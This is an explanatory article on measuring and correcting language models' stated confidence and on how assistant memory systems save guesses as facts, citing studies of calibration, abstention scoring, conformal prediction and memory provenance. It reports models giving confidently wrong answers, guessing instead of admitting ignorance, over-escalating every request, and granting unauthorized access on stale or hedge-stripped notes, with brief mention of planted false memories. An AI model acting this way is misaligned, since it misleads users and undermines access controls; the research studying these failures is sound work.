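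## Measuring and correcting a model's confidence in a cause

ChatGPT's grades for Geoffrey Fowler's heart ranged from F to B, and the first F came with no indication of how likely it was to be wrong. An assistant could instead attach a probability to each cause it proposes. The probabilities help only if they are roughly right, which researchers have to check by comparing them with known answers.

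### Scoring a stated probability

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by their stated confidence, then compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, acc is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf is their average confidence. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 60 of them are right, its ECE is 0.30.

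Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how answers are binned by confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 82% confidence, of which 72 are right, and another 100 at 88%, of which 98 are right. A single bin from 80% to 90% has an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 85%, so the ECE is 0. Splitting that bin at 85% raises the ECE to 0.10.

ECE also doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that told every tired person "59% likely to be short sleep" could have an ECE of 0 without helping anyone tell whether they were an exception. AUROC measures this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so confidence assigned at random would score 0.5 on average.

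The rate of confident errors counts the mistakes most likely to mislead someone:

$$\text{UCER}_\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{answer } i \text{ is wrong and } q_i \ge \tau\right]$$

Here $q_i$ is the confidence stated for answer $i$, and $\tau$ is a cut-off such as 0.8.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

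$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. A wrong answer scores 0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.36 at 0.6. If the answer is right, the scores are 0.01 and 0.16. Saying 0.9 instead of 0.6 therefore lowers the score by 0.15 when the answer is right and raises it by 0.45 when it is wrong, which improves the average score only if the answer is right more than 75% of the time.

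More generally, if an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for stating $q$ is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q = p$, so stating the true probability gives the lowest expected score. If short sleep has a probability of 59%, stating 59% gives an expected score of 0.242, and claiming 90% raises it to 0.338. Without the squaring, the score would be the plain distance between $q$ and the outcome, and claiming 100% would do better than stating 59%.

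All of these formulas require someone to find out whether each answer was right, so the evidence comes from questions with an answer key.

### Medical questions without the right option

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for an answer and a confidence level. Each question appeared in four versions, one without a warning and three with increasingly strong warnings. The mildest warning was that "some clinical details may be incomplete", and the strongest was that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. Each cell below gives the result without a warning, then with the strongest one. Confident errors are wrong answers given with confidence above 80%.

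| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% → 84% | 81% → 80% | 0.04 → 0.05 | 3% → 3% |
| GPT-4o | 78% → 80% | 91% → 90% | 0.12 → 0.08 | 18% → 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% → 68% | 90% → 86% | 0.19 → 0.18 | 25% → 16% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75% → 75% | 91% → 90% | 0.17 → 0.15 | 22% → 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% → 50% | 99% → 97% | 0.49 → 0.47 | 50% → 49% |

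GPT-5 was well calibrated and, if anything, slightly underconfident. Mistral was right half the time and almost certain every time.

The warnings were false. The questions had not changed, the right option was still there, and accuracy stayed about the same, so a calibrated model should have stayed about as confident. Tahermazandarani and colleagues instead treat the steady confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty. The warnings did reduce confident errors, by more than a quarter for GPT-4o and by about a third for GPT-4o-mini.

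The second test was harder. The researchers removed the right option and put "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" in its place.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19% | 69% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 87% | 42% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 16% | 97% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | 100% | 76% |

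(LLaMA-3's figures are slightly inconsistent. The paper gives its share of wrong answers as 80%, which is less than its share of confident wrong answers.)

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence fell. Fewer than a quarter of its wrong answers had a confidence above 80%, compared with about 70% of GPT-4o's. Even so, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.04 on questions that included the right answer to 0.60 on questions that didn't. Good calibration when the right answer is present evidently does not guarantee good calibration when it is missing. The true cause may also be missing when an assistant suggests a few reasons for someone's tiredness.

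The test left all the clinical details in place, though, so a model could work out the right answer, see that it wasn't listed, and reject "insufficient information" as untrue. An option reading "none of these" would have been fairer. This problem might excuse some of the failures to abstain, but it can't excuse choosing a wrong option with 97% confidence.

LLaMA-3's stated confidence was also much higher than the probabilities it computed for its answers. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, including the letters A to D. LLaMA-3 gave its chosen letter an average probability of 28%, barely more than the 25% of a blind guess, but reported a confidence of 97%. A developer with access to those probabilities would have had some warning, but a user sees only the stated confidence.

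### Asking for a number and correcting it

Newer models can do well when asked directly for their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, and so best, Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by stating 50% every time.

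Five of the models also did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25%. This is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because a model that states 59% confidence and is right 59% of the time has an expected score of 0.242, which is also worse than 0.1875. The random guesser scores better because it is easier to predict that a random guess will be wrong. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how predictable the answers are, so it is safest for comparing models on the same questions.

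Fifty of the questions asked about things a person could know only by having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They resemble the tired person's question because the answer depends on facts that the model doesn't have. The models usually stated 25% confidence, which is encouraging, although the stronger ones were right more often than that. But that figure follows from having four options to choose from. Someone who asks why they are tired doesn't list the possible causes, so a model can't work out its confidence in the same way.

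Results are worse on a task closer to guessing about a person. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could infer an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a high figure was better evidence of which model had given it than of whether the answer was right.

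Confident mistakes also persist in current models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six laboratories and found that, of the 167 wrong answers with a numeric confidence, 72% had a confidence of 80% or above. After a provisional review of disputed scores, fewer answers counted as wrong, and the share fell to about 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used a wider range.

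Better prompts don't seem to fix overconfidence. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on questions about medical images. All eight were overconfident, larger models were no better, and no prompting strategy consistently helped.

A simple correction afterwards, Platt scaling, worked much better. It uses questions with known answers to fit a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy. If answers stated at 90% have been right 60% of the time, the program replaces 90% with 60%. On open-ended questions, this cut the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042 for the mid-sized models. But it left AUROC unchanged because the curve keeps the answers in the same order, so a wrong answer given with high confidence still ranks above a right one given with less. To change the order, Byun and colleagues added a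 second signal, which estimated whether an answer depended on the image. This raised AUROC by 5.3 percentage points on average.

A company could do something similar for inferred causes if it had enough cases in which somebody later found the cause. Blood tests would supply some of these cases, but doctors tend to order the tests for people they already suspect are ill. A curve fitted to those patients could therefore be badly wrong for everyone else who asks an app about tiredness.

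### Asking the same question several times

Another way to estimate confidence is to see whether a model repeats itself. Semantic entropy does this in three steps. The program samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If every answer has the same meaning, $H$ is 0.

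*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B. A very small model, Qwen 0.5B, answered D, and the probabilities of its words suggested complete certainty. But when sampled five times, it answered D, A, B, D and C. D had a share of 0.4 and the other three answers had 0.2 each, so the entropy was 1.92 bits. This was above the program's limit of 1.34, so the program passed the question to a larger model, which answered B.

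This works when a model makes up a different answer each time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls such errors confabulations, meaning arbitrary answers given without enough knowledge to support them. The method fails when every sample contains the same mistake. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and got an AUROC of only 0.58. Classifiers based on the model's internal activity scored 0.77 to 0.92, but fitting one requires examples labelled right or wrong.

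When a model guesses at personal causes, there is a serious risk that its repeated answers share the same mistake. If it answers "short sleep" five times out of five, the entropy is 0, which looks like certainty, even though short sleep was the cause only 59% of the time in the invented figures for the tired person.

The grouping is also partly a matter of choice. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) points out that two defensible groupings can produce different probabilities from the same model. Suppose the five answers are "late nights", "a new baby", "insomnia", "a noisy street" and "sleep apnoea" (a disorder that interrupts breathing). The entropy is 0 if they all count as "bad sleep" and 2.32 bits, the highest possible for five answers, if they count separately. Counting them separately is more useful for someone deciding what to do,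 because an earlier bedtime won't help much if the cause is a new baby.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence in training

Developers commonly train models by rewarding right answers and giving nothing for wrong ones, which leaves no reason to admit doubt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains an alternative called RLCR, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

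If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $q$, the expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. Stating the true probability makes the second term zero and leaves $p^2$, which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing its most probable answer and stating its confidence accurately.

Some scoring rules that reward honest confidence can still favour deliberately wrong answers. In this example, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, minus a penalty for inaccurate confidence. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right and 50% confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so training would favour it. With the Brier penalty, the wrong answer still earns 0, but the honest 50% answer earns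 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, used this reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the patient records in DDXPlus. The ECE of its top answer was 0.02, compared with 0.34 after training for correctness alone, and accuracy was 55% instead of 50%. On programming problems, the same change reduced the ECE only from 0.56 to 0.53. In the medical task, a diagnosis counted as right if it was on the dataset's list of plausible diseases for that patient. The 0.02 therefore measures how well the model's confidence matched that list, rather than the disease the patient turned out to have.

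Other work supports the general approach. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also used a Brier-type reward, which sharply reduced ECE and overconfident wrong answers and slightly improved accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead trained a model to imitate confidence targets built with the help of such scoring rules. On mathematics problems, the model reached an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.18, better than the same training achieved with four other kinds of target.

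Puri and colleagues also trained models to give three answers at once, each with its own confidence. This should suit inferred causes, because a model trained to give one answer tends to repeat it. Thirty separate answers from such a model contained about four different diagnoses on average, while ten lists of three from a model trained to give lists contained about eight. However, the first choice in a list was less accurate. With the calibration reward, it was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the model that gave a single answer.

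The model's confidences in its suggestions tended to add up to 100%. In one example, it gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%, which leaves no probability for any other disease if only one is the cause. This made the model badly overconfident in a test of factual questions from which the researchers had removed some of the relevant text. Fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer, but it still tended to divide 100% among its three suggestions. A calibrated model would usually have left most of the probability for the catch-all, the possibility that the answer was something else. Further training did not correct the problem, although in principle it could have.

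### Making "I don't know" worth saying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing partly because popular tests reward it. Nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit. On those nine, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

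$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and naming short sleep at 59% earns 0.18 on average. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the same guess loses 0.64. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four models with 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the question stated no penalty, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of the questions and its right answers from 49% to 42%. Most people would accept that trade, but an ordinary accuracy score reflects only the 7-point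 drop in right answers. When the question stated the penalty, the safeguard improved all four models' scores.

Stating the penalty was not enough by itself. Without the safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all finished below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. All four were strong models when the researchers tested them.

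Training can make a model respond to the threshold. An earlier attempt had failed, and He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, worked out why. The training method compared several answers to the same question, subtracted their average reward and divided by the standard deviation. If half the answers were right and half were wrong, the right ones got +1 and the wrong ones got −1 whether the penalty was 1 point or 9, so the model had little to learn from. He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds so the largest penalties wouldn't dominate training.

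As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which the 4-billion-parameter model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. Raising the target did make the model more cautious, but its accuracy was still 9 points short of the 90% target. The training questions had answer keys, and the study did not test whether the caution carries over to causes that nobody has recorded.

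Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out errors that depend on context missing from the prompt. The tired person's prompt lacks nearly all the context that matters. Answering "I don't know" would be accurate but not much help, and asking how long they sleep would be better than either that or guessing. The right threshold also depends on what the person would do with the answer.

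### Lists that usually contain the true cause

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one, and chooses the size of the set so that it contains the truth at a promised rate:

$$P(\text{true cause is in the set}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the guarantee is 90%. Suppose a clinic has 99 past cases with confirmed causes. For each case, the program records 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true cause. It then takes the 90th smallest of the 99 numbers. If this is 0.85, then in future cases the program lists every cause to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a patient 59% for short sleep, 20% for stress and 8% for anaemia, the list would contain short sleep and stress.

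The method doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated, though poor probabilities make the lists longer. It requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means it could have come from the same pool. A clinic might satisfy this for its own patients, but an app whose users never learn why they are tired has no old cases to start from.

Open-ended questions add another limit, because the program can include only causes that the model has proposed. If the true cause appears among the model's samples in 70% of cases, no selection from those samples can include it in 90% of cases. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls this the "matchability ceiling". *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) therefore offers a guarantee only when the user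 accepts a high enough risk of missing the truth. This makes van Fraassen's "bad lot" problem explicit, but the program still needs cases with known answers to estimate how often the true cause is missing from the samples.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to decide when a model should answer. An earlier approach limited the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. A model could meet a 5% limit by answering only 5% of questions and getting them all wrong. The newer method is instead meant to guarantee the accuracy of the answers the model gives.

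The basic guarantee is also an average over everyone. Suppose 90% of tired people have common causes and 10% have rare ones. Lists that contain the true cause for 95% of the first group and 45% of the second would meet a 90% target exactly. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the threshold to the question, and came close to its target for inventions and landmarks separately. Adjusting the threshold for someone with a rare disease is harder, because the program would have to recognise from the symptoms that the case was unusual.

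## How stored guesses become facts in an assistant's memory

A probability is useful later only if it is saved with the guess. Suppose an assistant tells the tired person that there is a 59% chance short sleep is the cause, then saves a note reading "User is tired because of poor sleep." If the person asks about headaches a month later, the note the assistant finds won't include the 59%.

### From a remark to a saved note

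Many assistants keep short notes about each user, because rereading every old conversation would be slow and expensive. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes how one memory product, Mem0, does this. A language model picks out facts worth keeping from each exchange. A second call to a model compares them with similar stored notes and decides whether to add, update or delete a note. An update replaces the old value and keeps no history.

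Suppose the tired person asks for a recipe and mentions that they are "probably not sleeping enough these days".

1. **Extraction:** The model writes "User does not get enough sleep", without "probably" or "these days".
2. **Storage:** The program saves this note but not the original sentence.
3. **Retrieval:** Six months later, the person asks why they can't concentrate. A search for notes with a related meaning finds the one about sleep.
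4. **Use:** The program adds the note to the model's prompt, and the model answers that the person can't concentrate because they don't sleep enough.

Nobody has checked how long the person sleeps, and they may have been sleeping well for months.

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 65 people. Only 4% followed a message in which the user had explicitly asked it to remember or forget something. They used GPT-4o to rate how well the users' words supported each memory, and it classed 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. For example, one user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT saved that he wanted to improve his energy levels "by adjusting his diet". Another asked for "bands like Nirvana", which became "User likes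 Nirvana."

These are reasonable guesses, and some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that the judge couldn't see. But Dash and colleagues counted earlier memories as support for later ones, so a guess ChatGPT had already saved could make a later one look well founded.

Health information may be especially prone to this. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examines the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and reports that ChatGPT's memory turned passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. Both studies cover an earlier version of the memory feature. OpenAI's newer version uses a background process called "dreaming" to combine many conversations into a single description of the user.

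### An outdated promotion

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested what models do with such notes. In the main task, a model controls access to a company's resources. Each user is a viewer, editor, admin or owner, in rising order of clearance, and the model can grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if the user's clearance is uncertain. In a second task, the model approves expenses against a remaining budget. Kwon compared two products that rewrite conversations into notes, Mem0 and LangMem, with a control that stores every message word for word.

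The harm can occur without an attacker. Suppose somebody mentions early in a conversation that Alice has become an admin. The company later reverses the promotion, leaving her a viewer, but the memory product never receives the conversation where this happens. Mem0 and LangMem both stored the promotion as an unqualified fact in all four test conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69%) with Mem0's notes and 12 of 16 (75%) with LangMem's. When the original conversation also included the reversal, both products updated their notes and the model wrongly granted no requests.

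The exact percentages depend on the mix of requests, because the model generally granted whatever an admin would be allowed to do, so they don't measure how often this happens in real companies. Kwon reports no result for the word-for-word control in this case, but an exact record of the conversation would have been just as out of date, so the missing news is partly to blame. Rewriting can still make old news harder to recognise. One of LangMem's notes read "Alice was promoted to admin last week", which will seem equally recent whenever a model reads it.

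Corrections are also often less direct than "Alice is a viewer now". Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, give the example of a user who cycles to work and later reports a broken leg without mentioning cycling. They tested models on 400 scenarios in which later news indirectly invalidated an earlier memory. The questions asked whether the old information still held, wrongly assumed that it did, or requested help that depended on noticing the change. The best model they evaluated got 55.2% right. Similarly, an assistant that had attributed the tired person's fatigue to their new baby would have to work out that this explanation may no longer hold when they mention that the baby now sleeps through the night.

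### Firm wording, hedges and labels

To find out what the models were responding to, Kwon put notes directly into the prompt and varied the wording. Every note claimed that Alice was an admin, although she was a viewer. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model wrongly granted.

| Wording of the note | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
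| Alice's clearance is admin | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, attributed to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, attributed to the "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Rumor has it Alice is an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| A user thinks Alice is an admin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

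The source made little difference. Attributing the claim to a user substantially reduced wrong grants only for Haiku, and the false mention of an official record changed nothing. Hedges usually reduced wrong grants, but "reportedly" did not, and four of the models treated it exactly like a firm statement. Eighteen of Sonnet's 19 explanations described the information as unverified, but Sonnet still granted the request. In the budget task, the source also made little difference, and hedges had a weaker effect.

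A newer model, GPT-5.4, wrongly granted only 5% of requests when the claim was hearsay, so stronger models may be better at detecting hedges. That won't help if the memory product has already removed the hedges.

Kwon's evidence that Mem0 and LangMem remove hedges is weaker than the evidence about how models respond to hedges. The products turned five remarks into confident records, but remarks such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday" are casual rather than uncertain. A test of another product, Zep, is more informative. Zep turned claims hedged with "rumor has it" into flat statements for 11 of 12 people, but did not do this to claims hedged with "probably" for any of the 12.

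Kwon also tried several repairs. Labelling the memory as unverified didn't work reliably. In the access task, it cut Sonnet's wrong grants from 77% to 18% and Haiku's to 33%, but Llama's fell only to 71%, and GPT-4o-mini's and Qwen's didn't change. Telling the models not to trust the memory, and to escalate any request that depended on it, eliminated wrong grants in this task. But when the memory was correct, the same instruction made all five models escalate every request instead of deciding any themselves.

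A second source worked much better. When Kwon gave three models a directory of everyone's true clearance, they decided every request correctly without escalating any. The directory was accurate by design, so this doesn't show what happens when the second source is also wrong. For the tired person, a few weeks of sleep records could be used to check the note "User does not get enough sleep", but they couldn't confirm that short sleep caused the tiredness.

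A simpler repair is to tell the model that writes the notes to keep any hedges. For hearsay, this reduced wrong grants from 45% to 10% without weakening firm statements. Memory products should be able to make this change easily, but it can't help when the model stated the original guess too confidently.

### From users' remarks to a model's own guesses

Kwon's hand-built scenarios concern remarks by users, so applying the results to causes that a model has guessed is an inference. The inference is plausible because "User is tired because of poor sleep" reads the same whether the user said it or the model guessed it. *REMI*'s personal graph has a similar weakness, since it adds guessed causes as nodes beside recorded ones. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an assistant that confuses its own statements with the user's may later repeat its errors as things the user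 told it. Rewriting the notes may not remove such errors. *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for false claims that survive as a model repeatedly rewrites its memory.

A stored guess can also prevent the assistant from finding evidence against it. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that fails several times to get a response from an online service. It saves "API X failed" and stops using the service, so it never discovers that the service was only temporarily overloaded. An assistant that has saved poor sleep as the cause of someone's tiredness might likewise keep asking about bedtimes and never about diet.

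*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a model's own stored guesses. The model wrote lessons from its past attempts at tasks such as household chores in a simulated home. Its only feedback was whether each attempt had succeeded, so it had to guess which of its actions had mattered. Lee and colleagues examined 355 failures, across five memory methods, on tasks that the model had solved in all three attempts without memory. Another model traced 52% of these failures to a stored item that the first model had followed. In 20% of the failures, the item was wrong.

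Lee and colleagues' remedy, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a summary and the full record of the attempt it came from. They instruct the model to consult these when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed attempt. On tasks the model usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5% of the time with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links added.

Rerunning the model without memory produced failures on 9.7% of those tasks, so many failures are normal variation between runs. The lessons also did more good than harm, raising the average score from 79.5 without memory to 87.0, while WikiTrace raised it to 90.2. Keeping the evidence for each inference is therefore better than discarding everything a model has inferred, although these lessons were about how to complete tasks, not why a person felt unwell.

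### Separating evidence from claims

MemIR, the system that Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, also preserves this link, which is a simple form of provenance (a record of where information came from and whether it was observed, stated or inferred). It stores three kinds of item. Evidence consists of exact passages from the conversation, cues are names, times and topics that help with searching, and claims are statements the model has written. Every cue or claim $x$ must point to at least one passage in the set of passages $S$:

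$$\emptyset \neq \text{sup}(x) \subseteq S$$

Here $\text{sup}(x)$ is the set of passages given as support for $x$. When a user asks a question, MemIR may find a passage or a cue first, but it can use either one only through a linked claim. The model that writes the answer receives the claims with their evidence, along with instructions to answer "insufficient evidence" if these aren't enough to answer the question.

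Jin and colleagues tested MemIR on BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about 20 very long conversations. It averaged 48.3 out of 100, compared with 40.7 for the next best system. On contradictions, it scored 32.3 against 20.6. On questions where the right response was to abstain, it scored 37.5, and the next best scored 25. Despite these clear improvements, MemIR still often answered when it shouldn't have.

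The support rule also requires only a link, which does not prove that the passage supports the claim. A model reading the coffee diary could write "late coffee ruins the user's sleep" and link to one passage about coffee and another about a bad night. Both passages would be accurate, and the claim would satisfy the rule even though stress explains the whole pattern.

Zhu and Wu's Agent Zero Memory keeps inferences apart from sourced facts. Each item has a date, a pointer to the evidence, and a tag for its origin, such as dialogue, document or inference. The program builds a separate store of curated facts about the user directly from the user's notes. When answering, the model can cite only items it has opened, and must abstain if they don't support an answer. The system scored 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo, two tests of memory for long conversations, beating the best previous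 results by 0.7 and 1.1 points.

In this design, the program can require the model to open a note before citing it, but can't ensure that the note is true or that it supports the answer. Zhu and Wu, who work for the system's developer, therefore claim too much when they say the design structurally excludes fabrication. The benchmark scores can't confirm their claim either, because they measure whether answers were right, not whether inferences stayed separate from facts. Research on memory errors often concentrates on lost information. For example, *MemTrace* (2026) has categories for information that a system fails to save, damages, deletes or fails to find, but none for a note that adds something nobody said.

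### Storing a probability with each guess

Liao and colleagues' system, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions and gives each one a probability. The note about the unresponsive service would include both "failed" and "temporarily overloaded". If a new observation supports a conclusion with strength $\Delta$, its probability $p$ becomes

$$p' = \min\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\bigr)$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, this gives 0.85, and a second observation of the same strength raises it to 0.925. If an observation supports a conflicting conclusion instead, the probability drops to 0.25.

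BeliefMem had the best average results on both of Liao and colleagues' benchmarks. In simulated household tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 54% for the next best memory system. When the researchers planted false conclusions in its memory, it corrected nearly twice as many as a version that stored single conclusions.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities are uncalibrated confidence scores. The system gives every new conclusion a probability between 70% and 90%, so it would store a 59% guess about short sleep as at least 70%. The formula also counts each observation as new support. Every bad night after late coffee would make coffee look like a more certain cause, although a hundred such nights can't separate its effect from that of stress.

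Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, uses Bayes' rule and takes the reliability of each statement into account. If there are only two possibilities, and a statement with reliability $r$ supports the one that currently has probability $p$, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{rp}{rp + (1-r)(1-p)}$$

A model estimates $r$ from the wording, so "confirmed" counts for more than "maybe". On ordinary conversations from LoCoMo, this method did no better than keeping the newest value. Singh then wrote 60 scenarios with conflicting statements. In the four types where confident wording was a good sign that a statement was true, the method got 100% right, compared with 67% for keeping the newest value and 90% for a language model that read all the original statements. In a fifth type, where the confident statements were false, the method got none right.

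That failure matters for inferred causes because language models can sound confident when they are wrong. Singh's remedy is to limit reliability by source:

$$r = \min(\text{trust in the source},\ \text{confidence of the wording})$$

Singh designed this limit to stop attackers from planting false memories, but it could also apply to a model's own guesses. Suppose the short-sleep explanation starts at a probability of 59%, and the assistant repeats its guess twice in confident language. If each repetition had a reliability of 0.9, the probability would rise to 93% and then 99% without any new evidence. Limiting the reliability of the assistant's own statements to 0.5 would keep the probability at 59%.

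The limit can reduce accuracy, which fell from 100% to 54% when true corrections came from a source with low trust. The limit also fails if a guess passes through a trusted tool and takes on the tool's higher rating. To prevent this, the system would have to track each statement back to its origin, which Singh describes as a requirement but leaves to future work.

### Checking a note before saving it

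Another approach is to have a model check each note against the conversation before saving it. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, tested this on 400 notes that memory systems had written from two sets of benchmark conversations. The cited passages didn't adequately support 43% of the notes in one set and 51% in the other. A search of the earlier conversation found support for about 60% of these, so checking only the cited passages would have rejected many good notes. About a fifth of all the notes still lacked support after the search.

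Liu and Zhao then had three models decide which notes to save. The table shows the percentage of unsupported notes that each model accepted. In the last column, the models also checked the relations between the facts in a note.

| Model | Cited passages only | With earlier conversation | With relations checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 85% | 81% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67% | 77% | 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 90% | 89% |

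All three models accepted most of the unsupported notes under every method. The earlier conversation helped them keep valid notes with incomplete citations, but it made Gemma and Llama accept more unsupported ones.

A note can combine true statements into an unsupported one. Liu and Zhao's example is "The user moved to Boston because of the new job." The conversation may establish that the user moved and has a new job, but not that the job caused the move. A real note from the study described a woman who hoped to found a sports academy as "actively building" it, and described her generally supportive friends as supporters of that project.

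Checking each fact separately tends to miss unsupported relations between facts. In a controlled test, it caught 16.5% of them with Qwen and none with Gemma. When Gemma also checked the relations, it caught 99%, but it rejected 23% of the valid notes that depended on several passages. More checking can also make a model too strict. When Liu and Zhao added four checks that they knew a valid note should pass, the share of valid notes that Gemma accepted fell from 93% to 3%.

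Notes can also change after they pass a check. Liu and Zhao followed notes through repeated rewriting and looked for changes in whether they described an event as planned, uncertain or real. With Gemma, 16% of notes had such a change after extraction, and 78% had one by the fourth round. The mix of notes also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

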